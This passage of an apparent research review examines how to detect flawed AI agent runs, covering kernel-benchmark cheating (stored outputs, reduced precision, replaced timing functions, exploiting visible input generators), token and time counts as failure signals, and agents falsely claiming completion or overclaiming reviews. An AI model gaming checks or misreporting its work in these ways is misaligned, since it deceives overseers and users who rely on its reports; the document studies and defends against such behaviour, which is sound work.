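A large speedup is even weaker evidence than a time below the floor, because it also depends on how slow the original program was. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents optimise three kernels. For one kernel, early versions appeared more than 1,000 times faster because they used stored outputs, and the final version was 93 times faster. For another, they report a 1,101-fold speedup as genuine. That kernel selects the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. If the list has no more than 2,048 items, all of them qualify, so the agents' program skips the scoring that the reference program still does. The explanation is convincing, though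 no person reviewed the code. The claim depends on the benchmark's correctness checks and on rules against cheating in the agents' instructions.

### Cheats above the floor

Most kernels take longer than the theoretical minimum, so an agent can also cheat to speed one up without going below that minimum. Suppose a legitimate program for the matrix product takes 0.40 milliseconds, and the agent halves this by calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires. The new time, 0.20 milliseconds, is still above the minimum of 0.14. Reduced precision was the most common kind of cheating in SOL-ExecBench, and it is probably among the hardest to detect from time alone, because the program does carry out the whole calculation. To catch it, Lin and colleagues tightened the limits on numerical error.

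Two programs that secretly used a GPU really were fast. The CPU and GPU on that machine share the same memory, so the same limit on moving data applies to both. A check for use of the wrong processor caught the programs.

Stored answers are easiest to detect when the real calculation needs a lot of arithmetic. Copying an old matrix product takes 0.02 milliseconds, while computing a new one takes at least 0.14. But some kernels only change each number in a matrix separately, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. These kernels read one matrix and write one, just as copying a stored answer does, so both take at least 0.02 milliseconds. This could affect many tasks, because data movement often limits speed in CANN Bench.

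A safety margin can let impossible times pass the check. Budanaz and colleagues use only the memory part of the formula, and they flag a time only if it would require more than twice their chip's peak bandwidth of 5.3 × 10¹² bytes per second. For the 4096 × 4096 product, this gives a floor of less than 0.01 milliseconds, so the impossible time of 0.02 milliseconds would pass. The margin makes false alarms less likely, but the benchmark then depends mainly on its other defences.

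Fresh inputs are the most important of these. One task asks for the first number in a list that exceeds a given value. The agents could read the program that generated the practice inputs, which always put the only match in the same part of the list. Twelve final answers searched that part first. They were correct on every practice input but would be wrong whenever an earlier match existed. A time floor is little help, since a correct program may also stop as soon as it finds a match. The judge rejected these answers because it tested them on inputs from another generator, hidden from the agents, which always added an earlier match.

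### Keeping the clock out of reach

All of this assumes that the reported time is real. In 134 of the submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected, the agent's code had replaced the functions that measure time. Such code can report any time, including a believable one slightly above the floor, so checking against the floor detects only faked times below it.

The timer must therefore run where the agent's code cannot change it. Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that the timing functions are still the original ones. Budanaz and colleagues go further and have an external judge time each submission, without using times produced by the submission itself. Gao and colleagues state as a general principle that the evaluator must control the whole measurement.

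Even if a program doesn't tamper with the timer, the measured time can be false because the timer stops too early. In CUDA-L1, programs did work that the timer did not cover. Budanaz and colleagues' judge therefore waits for the processor to finish all its work before stopping the timer. SOL-ExecBench and CANN Bench also restrict programs that run several streams of work on the chip at once. This prevents untimed work but also rules out some legitimate ways of making a program faster.

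### Why most agent tasks have no such floor

The calculation works for kernels because the task specifies the output exactly, and the input sizes largely determine how much data the program must move. Fresh inputs also make it impossible to compute the answer in advance. However, the arithmetic half of the formula is a minimum only for a particular method, because mathematicians don't know the smallest number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices.

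Most work that people give to agents lacks these properties. No formula gives the number of files an agent must read to find a bug, or the number of searches it needs to answer a research question. Individual steps, such as a request to a distant server, can still have a minimum time, but the sum of these times is a minimum for the whole task only if every step is necessary.

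## Total tokens and time in successful and failed runs

On average, coding agents use more tokens and take longer in failed runs than in successful ones. This is a problem for treating a run as suspicious because it used far fewer tokens or much less time than other runs, a natural check when nobody can calculate how little work a task needs. The check relies on bad runs tending to use less. But most of these averages mix easy tasks with hard ones, so they are weak evidence about whether a run with unusually low usage on a particular task is likely to be bad.

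### Failed runs cost more on average

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, all running the same model. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each task, the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Each release attempted each task twice, for a total of 3,500 runs, each limited to 600 seconds.

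Solved tasks took an average of 258,700 tokens and 7.2 tool calls, compared with 697,700 tokens and 12.95 tool calls for unsolved tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that an agent quickly recognises a correct fix and stops, but keeps editing, testing and rereading if it hasn't found one.

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same pattern in four agents from different companies. Each agent made one attempt at each of 404 bugs, mostly in Java programs, that require changes in several separate places in the code. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average for successful repairs, then the average for failed ones.

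| Agent | Bugs repaired | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running time (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93% | 3.8 million / 7.9 million | 17,510 / 27,150 | 346 / 642 | $1.88 / $3.69 |
| Codex | 87% | 91,800 / 121,600 | 5,770 / 14,770 | 310 / 1,332 | $0.17 / $0.30 |
| Gemini CLI | 43% | 1.2 million / 6.7 million | 3,850 / 12,820 | 152 / 472 | $0.37 / $2.02 |
| Qwen Code | 27% | 1.6 million / 2.3 million | 6,930 / 9,560 | 335 / 451 | $0.49 / $0.62 |

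Every measure in the table is higher for failed repairs than for successful ones, but the size of the gap varies. Codex's failed repairs used 1.3 times as many input tokens as its successful ones and took 4.3 times as long. For Gemini CLI, the gap was larger in input tokens than in time.

The input figures for Claude Code include cached tokens and are calculated from the averages and percentages that Nashid and colleagues report. Claude Code read about twice as much input in failed repairs as in successful ones, nearly all of it from the cache. Nashid and colleagues also count new, uncached input separately, and this averaged 799 tokens in successful repairs and 245 in failed ones. Taken alone, that count would wrongly suggest that failed repairs used less input.

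Codex did not log its token use, so the researchers estimated it from the recorded prompts and responses. The estimate is so far below the other agents' input that it may not count the history Codex repeatedly reread. Comparing one agent's successes with its failures is therefore safer than comparing different agents.

Part of the gap could arise because some runs get further than others and accumulate a longer history. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models develop programs over 5 to 15 rounds. Each round added or changed requirements, and a run ended at the first round in which the program failed its tests. To allow for the differences in history, the researchers compared passing and failing runs at the same round.

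Agents still wrote more in failing runs than in successful ones, 1.1 times as much in the first round and 3.1 times as much in the sixth, although the sixth-round figure is based on only 54 failures. Shen and colleagues call the direction of cause and effect ambiguous, because a program already in poor shape can cause both the extra effort and the failure. Their comparison still combines different models and tasks.

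### How difficulty can reverse the comparison

Successful and failed runs can differ in total tokens and time because the tasks differ, because the models differ, or because runs of one model on the same task vary. Only the last kind of difference is relevant to an alarm for runs that use unusually few tokens or little time. Whoever receives the alarm already knows the model and the task, and needs to find out whether this run did less than it should have.

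Differences between tasks can hide the answer or even reverse it, because a hard task tends to raise both the cost of a run and its chance of failing. Suppose a model attempts one easy task and one hard task ten times each, with these invented results:

| Task | Successful runs | Average tokens | Failed runs | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 200,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Hard | 1 | 900,000 | 9 | 750,000 |
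| Both together | 10 | 270,000 | 10 | 685,000 |

On each task, the failed runs used fewer tokens on average than the successful ones. Across both tasks combined, the failed runs averaged two and a half times as many tokens, because nine of the ten failures happened on the hard task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The combined averages are close to those Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured, so figures like theirs are equally compatible with failed runs using fewer tokens on every task and with failed runs using more on every task.

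The reversal matters for any alarm with a single cut-off. An alarm that flagged every run under 250,000 tokens would flag all ten runs on the easy task, nine of which succeeded, and miss all nine failures on the hard one. Flagging every run that used fewer tokens than the average for its task (190,000 for the easy one and 765,000 for the hard one) would find all ten failures and nothing else. Token counts vary far more in real runs, so no such rule would work perfectly, but a rule for flagging low token counts has to be relative to the task.

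Ben Sghaier and colleagues use this kind of correction when they compare releases. For each task, they take the average cost over all releases and both attempts, and express each release's cost as a percentage above or below it:

deviation = (cost − average cost for the task) ÷ average cost for the task × 100

In the example, the deviation is −47% for the failed run on the easy task and −2% for the failed runs on the hard task. The averages of 258,700 tokens for solved tasks and 697,700 for unsolved tasks don't include this correction.

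Task difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap in both studies. In the harness study, a release's two attempts at the same task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. If every attempt had had the overall average 30.5% chance of success, the two outcomes would have differed in about 42% of cases. They differed in only 12.3%, so the outcome depended heavily on the task. Only about 215 of the 1,750 pairs therefore contain a success and a failure by the same release on the same task, and only those pairs allow a direct test of whether the failed attempt used fewer tokens or less time.

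Nashid and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per bug, so their results can't be used to compare an agent's successful and failed runs on the same bug. The agents failed more often on harder bugs. The researchers scored each bug by how much its required changes differ from each other and how far apart they are. Depending on the agent, the median score was 0.31 to 0.40 for the bugs it repaired and 0.45 to 0.47 for the ones it didn't. For the two strongest agents, the averages for failed runs also come from few cases, 29 for Claude Code and 51 for Codex, and these are likely to be unusually hard bugs.

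### Several runs on the same task

The best evidence on runs that use few tokens comes from Bai and colleagues, who ran eight models four times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 16,000 runs in total. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder and three versions of Claude Sonnet, and all used the OpenHands harness.

Token use varied widely between runs of the same model on the same task. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but it could use up to 30 times as many. The task with the highest average used about 7 million more tokens than the task with the lowest, and tasks that used more tokens also varied more from run to run.

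Bai and colleagues found, as the other studies did, that tasks using more tokens had lower success rates, and this held for every model. They also ranked each model's four attempts at the same task from cheapest to most expensive and estimated how success changed with rank. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they repeated the analysis with output tokens, success also rose in the middle ranks but fell in the highest.

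The run that uses the fewest tokens of the four is somewhat more likely to be wrong than the run that uses the next fewest, which is the opposite of what the averages across tasks suggest. This gives some support for being suspicious of runs that use few tokens, but the effect is small. If the run with the fewest tokens failed 40% of the time and the other three failed 35% of the time, a person who checked only the runs with the fewest tokens would find failures in 40% of them, compared with about 36% for someone who checked runs at random.

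Ranking runs by token count also discards the size of the gaps between them, which would be useful for an alarm. The run with the fewest tokens out of four gets the same rank whether it used 95% of the tokens of the next one or 5%. If runs with extremely few tokens were usually bad but rare, the ranking would mostly reflect ordinary variation and understate the effect. Runs that differ by a factor of 30 would be the most interesting to examine, although some of these gaps may come from one run with very many tokens rather than one with very few.

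When token counts vary by the typical factor of two, hardly any runs are extreme. If the smallest of four token counts is c and none is more than 2c, the average is at most (c + 2c + 2c + 2c) ÷ 4 = 1.75c. The run with the fewest tokens then uses at least 57% of the average, so a rule that flags runs below half the average would not flag any of them.

When some runs on a task used more tokens than others, the extra tokens often went into repetition. Agents in those runs viewed and edited the same files again much more often. This may explain why using more tokens did not bring more success, because rereading a file lengthens the history without adding anything new. Not every high-token run follows this pattern, and some of the repeated edits may have been reasonable second attempts.

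### Differences between models

A token count that is low for one model can be high for another. In Bai and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. To check that this wasn't because some models got further on hard problems, the researchers compared token use separately on the 230 tasks that every model solved and the 100 that every model failed. The models' ranking by token use stayed roughly the same in both groups, so heavy use seems to depend on the model rather than the task.

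Most models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved, but the increase ranged from less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think models can't reliably detect when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep running. If that is right, a sudden rise in token use is a clearer sign of trouble for Kimi-K2 than for GPT-5.

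Models that use more tokens are not reliably better or worse. In Bai and colleagues' study, models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but Kimi-K2 used the most and was the least accurate, and GPT-5 was accurate with relatively few. Shen and colleagues' results are also mixed. Their main score is the average share of a task's rounds that at least one of four attempts completed. The table shows five of their 13 models.

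| Model | Score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 50,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 734,200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 53,000 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 1.9 | 18,500 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B wrote almost the same amount but scored 54.0 and 4.6. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the lowest score and the lowest output. The researchers scaled up the counts for runs that stopped early, so early stopping alone doesn't explain Doubao's low output. Doubao's result would suggest distrusting runs with little output, but Claude Opus 4.7's would count against doing so. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between score and output, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3.

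Changing the harness can also change token counts. Later releases of Qwen Code used many more tokens with the same model, but across the 35 releases, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found practically no correlation between token use and success (−0.02). The same study found a large gap in token use between solved and unsolved tasks. Both results can hold because the first compares releases and the second compares tasks.

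### Estimating what a task should cost

Setting an alarm relative to the task requires an estimate of how many tokens and how much time the task normally takes. The best source is past runs of the same model on the same task, but outside benchmarks, people usually give an agent a task only once.

Human judgements of difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use. Professional developers had estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified task would take a person, and Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the agents' token use. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

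An operator who relied on the ratings would be very suspicious of those low-token runs on tasks rated hard. Bai and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that a model's prior knowledge or search strategy can make a task easy for it even if people find it hard. But prior knowledge could also include a memory of the published fix, and the token count would look the same.

An agent can also forecast its own token use. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and run preliminary commands, then asked it for a forecast without attempting the repair. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and the forecasts were too low for every model, particularly for input tokens. They are therefore unsuitable for detecting runs that used unusually few tokens, because an agent that skipped a large part of the work could still exceed its forecast.

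Forecasts also use tokens. A forecast took less than 6% as many tokens as the task for GPT-5.2, and 32% as many for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it. For those two models, running the task a second time would use fewer tokens and give a better baseline.

### What an expensive run can mean

Runs that use very large amounts of tokens or time are mostly hard tasks and loops. Totals alone don't separate the two, since an agent on a hard task may reread a file for good reason. The kinds of action are more informative. Edits made up 43% of Gemini CLI's actions in failed repairs and 26% in successful ones, while test runs made up 17.5% and 23%. It often made three edits in a row without testing. Claude Code's failed repairs instead had more searching and less editing than its successful ones.

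Gemini CLI's failures also show that a run can use many tokens and still leave out necessary work. These runs used more than five times as many input tokens as the successful ones, but a smaller share of their actions went to checking the result. Checking for skipped work only in runs with low token counts would miss these failures.

Some careful runs use a lot of tokens because of events outside the agent's control. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 failures in live computer systems, which the agent has to diagnose and then repair. It also adds brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashes and restarts. An agent that investigates these disturbances before ruling them out will probably use more tokens than one that ignores them, but a good engineer would investigate them too.

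### What a cheap run can mean

Short runs, which use few tokens and little time, are harder to interpret because they include some of the best runs and some of the worst. Many are easy successes, which is probably why solved tasks have short runs on average. An alarm for short runs will therefore regularly flag agents that worked efficiently.

Other runs use few tokens because the agent gives up or accepts its work too early. Giving up can sometimes be detected without token or time data. Depending on the release, Qwen Code changed the code in 52 to 94% of tasks, so between 6 and 48% ended with nothing to test. These agents did not necessarily all give up, since the 600-second limit may have stopped some of them. A slow run that the harness stops early can also have a low token count.

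Stopping too soon is harder to notice when the agent delivers something. Clark and colleagues tested three agents with several models, and success rates ranged from 38.1 to 72.6% for diagnosis and 40.4 to 78.5% for repair. When a problem combined several faults, the agents tended to reach only partial conclusions. In one problem, a scheduling mistake prevents a monitoring service from starting while a wrong network port makes users' requests fail. An agent that stopped after finding the scheduling mistake would have a short run and a correct finding, but users would still get errors.

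Such a run should fail both of Clark and colleagues' checks, even though the agent would have invented nothing. In the first check, a language model compares the diagnosis with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and at least seven answers must be favourable. In the second, a program tests whether the system has recovered.

In the remaining short, low-token runs, the agent skipped the work and claimed a result anyway. None of these five studies counts these runs, because they label failure and not fabrication. The coding studies count a run as successful if the program passes its tests and as failed otherwise. A failed run may end with an honest admission, a wrong answer given in good faith, or an invented test report, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

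Shortcuts that pass the tests count as successes. If they also use few tokens and little time, as copying a known answer would, they lower the averages for successful runs and widen the gap between successful and failed runs that makes short runs look trustworthy. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent this by checking whether a program could pass with hard-coded outputs, and they revised or removed tasks with problems they couldn't resolve. To find out whether short runs contain more fabrication, researchers would need to run one model repeatedly on one task and label each run by what the agent did, not only by whether it passed the tests.

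## Claims of completion after too little work

An agent that stops early does the most damage when it also reports that the task is finished, because the user then has little reason to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares the number of actions in failed runs where the agent claimed success with the number in those where it admitted failure. Agents that falsely claimed success had taken fewer actions on easy tasks but more on hard ones, which gives little support to a simple rule that low activity signals a false claim.

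### How common false success is

Advani's first dataset holds 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The runs come from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's automatic grader marked 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures.

To find false successes among the failed runs, Advani searched each agent's last message for fixed phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" count as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" count as an admission. A failed run with only a claim is a false success, one with only an admission is an honest failure, and one with both or neither is ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

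| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

False successes make up 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs. They are rare in telecom, possibly because the simulated customer there can independently check the system's state. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The share of failures that are false successes ranges from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

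The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so no one has to interpret their wording. Advani excluded runs that ended without a status, and also excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent wrote "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from before 2025, so this percentage is a poor guide to current agents.

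Newer models still make false claims. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, three models falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those ended at a budget limit. A low rate of false claims can therefore mean that the harness stopped the agent before it could make one.

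The labels also depend on the grader. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists checks on both the database and what the agent told the customer. An agent can therefore make the right changes, report them truthfully and still fail. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the agent completed all five expected actions and gave the correct total of $708, but failed because the grader required "1628". If that agent had closed with "successfully", Advani's rule would have counted a correct run as a false success. Errors also occur in the other direction. *Veritas* (2026) found tau2-bench tasks on which the official grader gives the same result to a correct run and to one in which the agent did nothing.

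### The number of calls before a false claim

Advani compared the average number of API calls (requests to an app) in the two kinds of failed AppWorld run.

| AppWorld tasks | Calls before a false success | Calls before an honest failure | False successes among these failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23 | 37 | 88.2% |
| Hard | 51 | 34 | 70.1% |

On easy tasks, agents that falsely claim to have finished seem to explore only briefly first, while those that admit failure have tried for longer. On hard tasks, agents that make false claims have often explored at length.

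An alarm for runs with fewer than 30 calls would flag a false success of average length on an easy task but not on a hard one. Raising the cut-off to 52 would flag both, but also an honest failure of average length at either level and probably many successful runs. *TabAgent* (2026) reports an average of 42.5 calls per task for AppWorld's normal test set and a maximum of 244, so 50 calls may be plenty for one task but only a fifth of what another requires.

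Setting a separate cut-off for each task would remove the distortion from mixing easy and hard tasks, but it would not solve this problem. On hard tasks, the runs that falsely claim success are the longer ones, so flagging unusually short runs would mostly catch agents that admitted failure.

A more serious limitation is that Advani's call counts leave out successful runs. Operators can already identify admitted failures from the status field, so what they need is a way to tell false claims of success from true ones. Successful runs on easy tasks may well take about 23 calls too.

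Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, more directly compared how much work agents did with how much they claimed. The researchers asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fitted within each model's input limit. They counted a file as opened if a tool's output contained at least one line found only in that file, which is a generous standard.

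In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The amount read is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will report an incomplete review honestly.

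Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Comparing the files each agent opened with those it was supposed to open would have exposed the false claims, whatever the total number of calls.

### Reading without changing anything

In AppWorld, the types of calls an agent made distinguished false successes from honest failures much better than the number of calls did. In false successes, agents tended to repeat GET calls, which read data (for example, fetching payment transactions several times), and then report completion. In honest failures, agents more often repeated POST calls, which usually change something (for example, placing the same order two or three times).

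Reviewers can check a claim of completion by looking in the trace for a step the task requires. If a task requires an agent to place an order and the trace contains no request to place one, the agent did not complete the task. A missing tool call is evidence of a fabricated result for the same reason.

The check has to specify the change that the task requires, because not every POST call changes the user's data. In one of Advani's example sequences, the agent reads the user's profile, logs in to the shopping app, reads the cart and reports that it has finished. The login and the report are both POST calls, so a rule that only looked for a POST call would accept the run.

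Some of the pattern may reflect the apps rather than the agents' behaviour. False successes made up 94.5% of failures in the music app and 65.2% in the shopping app, so a program that learned to associate orders with honest failure could partly be recognising shopping tasks. The strongest sign of honest failure was also unrelated to changing data. The agent sent its completion report and then read the user's profile again, as if starting over.

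Even a carefully written check would miss many false claims, because agents often do part of the work. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle a patient's case through long administrative procedures. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 3% of those 744 contained no operations. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% were false.

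*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave to developers during real coding work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In another case the paper studied, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. The run contained many calls and real changes, so checking for a low call count or for read-only runs would not have flagged it. The missing evidence was a change in the repository that the developer had specified.

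Reading back the result doesn't guarantee an honest report either. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports of completion and found that the agent had checked its work first in all but one. In six, the agent found nothing at the target and still reported the task as done.

### Detectors trained on words and calls

Advani trained simple classifiers to find false successes. They count words and pairs of neighbouring words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which indicate a false success. The words come from the agent's closing message in tau2-bench, and in AppWorld they are the names of the agent's calls, in the order it made them.

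On tasks that did not appear in training, the main detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. The tau2-bench figure is more useful because that detector had to distinguish false successes from true ones, whereas the AppWorld detector, like the call counts, only had to distinguish false successes from honest failures.

Advani's detectors did not transfer well to a new kind of work. When trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, their best AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simple linear version back to 0.83, but the main detector, which uses decision trees, fell to 0.54 with the same examples. Changing the agent's model mattered less, with an average AUROC of 0.91 on models left out of training.

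Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of tau2-bench runs with the highest scores gives a recall of 72% and a precision of 50%. That may be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should read, but not for blocking runs automatically.

The recall of 72% and precision of 50% probably overstate performance on new tasks. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, but only 0.83 on new ones. If the scores of both kinds of run follow bell curves of equal width, the recall and precision above correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94, while an AUROC of 0.83 would mean a recall of about 45% and a precision of about 31%.

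### Whether the detector only relearns its labels

The tau2-bench result may be circular, because Advani used phrases in the closing message to label the false successes and then trained a detector on the same message. The detector's most influential features include "has been" and "successfully", which are also in the labelling rule.

Advani reports three controls. Removing the 30 most influential features lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on the conversation without its closing message still gave an AUROC of 0.924, so the earlier text also helps prediction. On AppWorld, the labels come from a status field and the features from API calls, so the two share no text.

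The controls only partly address the objection, because removing 30 features leaves hundreds of related words. The 0.924 figure appears to come from a test in which training and test runs shared tasks, so the detector could have learned which tasks tend to fail. The AppWorld result avoids the shared wording but again leaves out true successes.

Advani also required a completion phrase in every false success but not in the true successes, which can include correct refusals. If 60% of true successes contained such a phrase, a detector that only looked for the phrase would have an AUROC of 0.70. A stricter test would compare false successes only with true successes that also claim completion.

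### Why language-model judges missed false claims

The usual alternative to a trained classifier is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, under the same five conditions. These included giving the judge a checklist, having it go through the run turn by turn, and removing the closing message. The best result on tau2-bench was an AUROC of 0.64. Three of the judges were also given the full task specification, including the expected actions, but none exceeded that score.

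Advani argues that the judges accepted confident closing language as proof of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with an admission of failure. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. An admission is good evidence of failure, so a sensible judge should give it weight. And when Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.58 to 0.64.

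On AppWorld, the judges saw API calls but no closing message, and Advani thinks they mistook a long, complex list of actions for completed work. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54, even with a reminder that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. But all 200 runs in this test failed, so a perfect judge would have rejected every one with equal confidence and scored 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that judges fail to recognise incomplete work.

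Advani also reports that, with 10% of runs flagged on tau2-bench, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found only 13%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of the runs. The detector still does better on AUROC, a measure that does not depend on how common false successes are, scoring 0.83 compared with the judge's 0.64.

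Later studies suggest that judges do much better when they compare specific claims or steps with the record. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Some of these faults left the final reply unchanged. A fairly small judge model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with such faults, but it flagged the corresponding faultless runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish between them. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

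Yang and colleagues got similar results on real coding reports with the newer GPT-6 Astra. When they simply asked the model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them with a precision of 79%. When it had to extract each claim and compare it with the record, guided by a list of common errors, it found 87% with a precision of 91%. Two of the researchers had labelled the claims using the same records, so these percentages measure agreement with careful readers. Even so, Advani's verdict on judges seems too general in light of these results.

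Checking steps does not catch every failure. Advani's turn-by-turn instructions produced AUROCs of at most 0.59, perhaps because an agent can fail a tau2-bench task by omitting a required action. Each fault in Mohammadi's study was a single altered step in an otherwise correct run, which is probably easier to spot.

### Correct results reached improperly

A run can also end in the right state even though the agent broke the rules or misinformed the user. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". The grader marks these runs as correct, so they do not overlap with Advani's false successes.

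The definition covers more than skipped steps. Cao and colleagues count a success as corrupt if the agent broke policy, described policy incorrectly, claimed to have done something it hadn't, misreported data, went against the user's wishes or failed to answer the user's questions. They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and used GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of successes that were corrupt and the average activity over all runs. The percentages for Kimi-K2-Thinking are calculated from its published success rates.

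| Model and domain | Corrupt share of successes | Tool calls | Tokens | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 27% | 7.8 | 71,200 | 124 |
| GPT-5, airline | 27% | 8.7 | 67,000 | 147 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 56% | 6.6 | 69,600 | 29 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 38% | 7.0 | 73,100 | 50 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 76% | 7.9 | 89,200 | 29 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 78% | 7.6 | 69,300 | 26 |

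In retail, GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 made almost the same number of tool calls, but Mistral's corrupt share was nearly three times as high. GPT-5 was by far the slowest of the three models and had the lowest corrupt share. Slower runs may be more careful, but with only three models, the difference in time may just reflect how fast each provider's model generates text.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 95% of them. This supports the judge's precision but doesn't show how many cases it missed. Most of the errors were misstated rules, wrong data or forbidden actions. Mismatches between what the agent said and what it did made up 18.9% of the errors for GPT-5, 14.7% for Mistral and 2.2% for Kimi. The simulator caused a few of these mismatches by ending the conversation as soon as the customer said yes, before the agent could act.

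Some corrupt successes involve too little work. In one, a customer asked Kimi to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to New York. Kimi opened three of the customer's five reservations, mistook a flight from Newark to Orlando for the right one and transferred the customer to a human agent. It never opened the correct reservation, but it received full marks because the right outcome was to cancel nothing. The run contained six tool calls, only one fewer than Kimi's airline average.

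Whether a step was necessary can be debatable. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a program that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and predicts the steps it should take. In one tau2-bench run with a perfect score, the predicted steps included reloading the reservation after cancelling it, to confirm that the cancellation had worked. The agent skipped this step. Reloading would have been prudent, since a tool can fail without reporting an error, but in this run the cancellation had gone through.

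## Length and confidence of reasoning as signs of a wrong answer

The time and token counts for a whole agent run cover tool calls, retries and a growing history as well as the model's own writing. Researchers have studied a simpler case in more detail, in which a model answers a single question without tools and a program or a second model checks the answer. They measure the length of the chain of thought and how confident the model seems. In most of these experiments, answers that follow a longer chain of thought are more likely to be wrong.

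### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

A model's chain of thought usually leads straight to an answer on an easy question, perhaps with one check. On a hard question, the model may try an approach, run into a contradiction, start again and settle for an answer no better supported than the ones it rejected. The extra length comes from this searching, which models probably do most on the questions they are most likely to get wrong.

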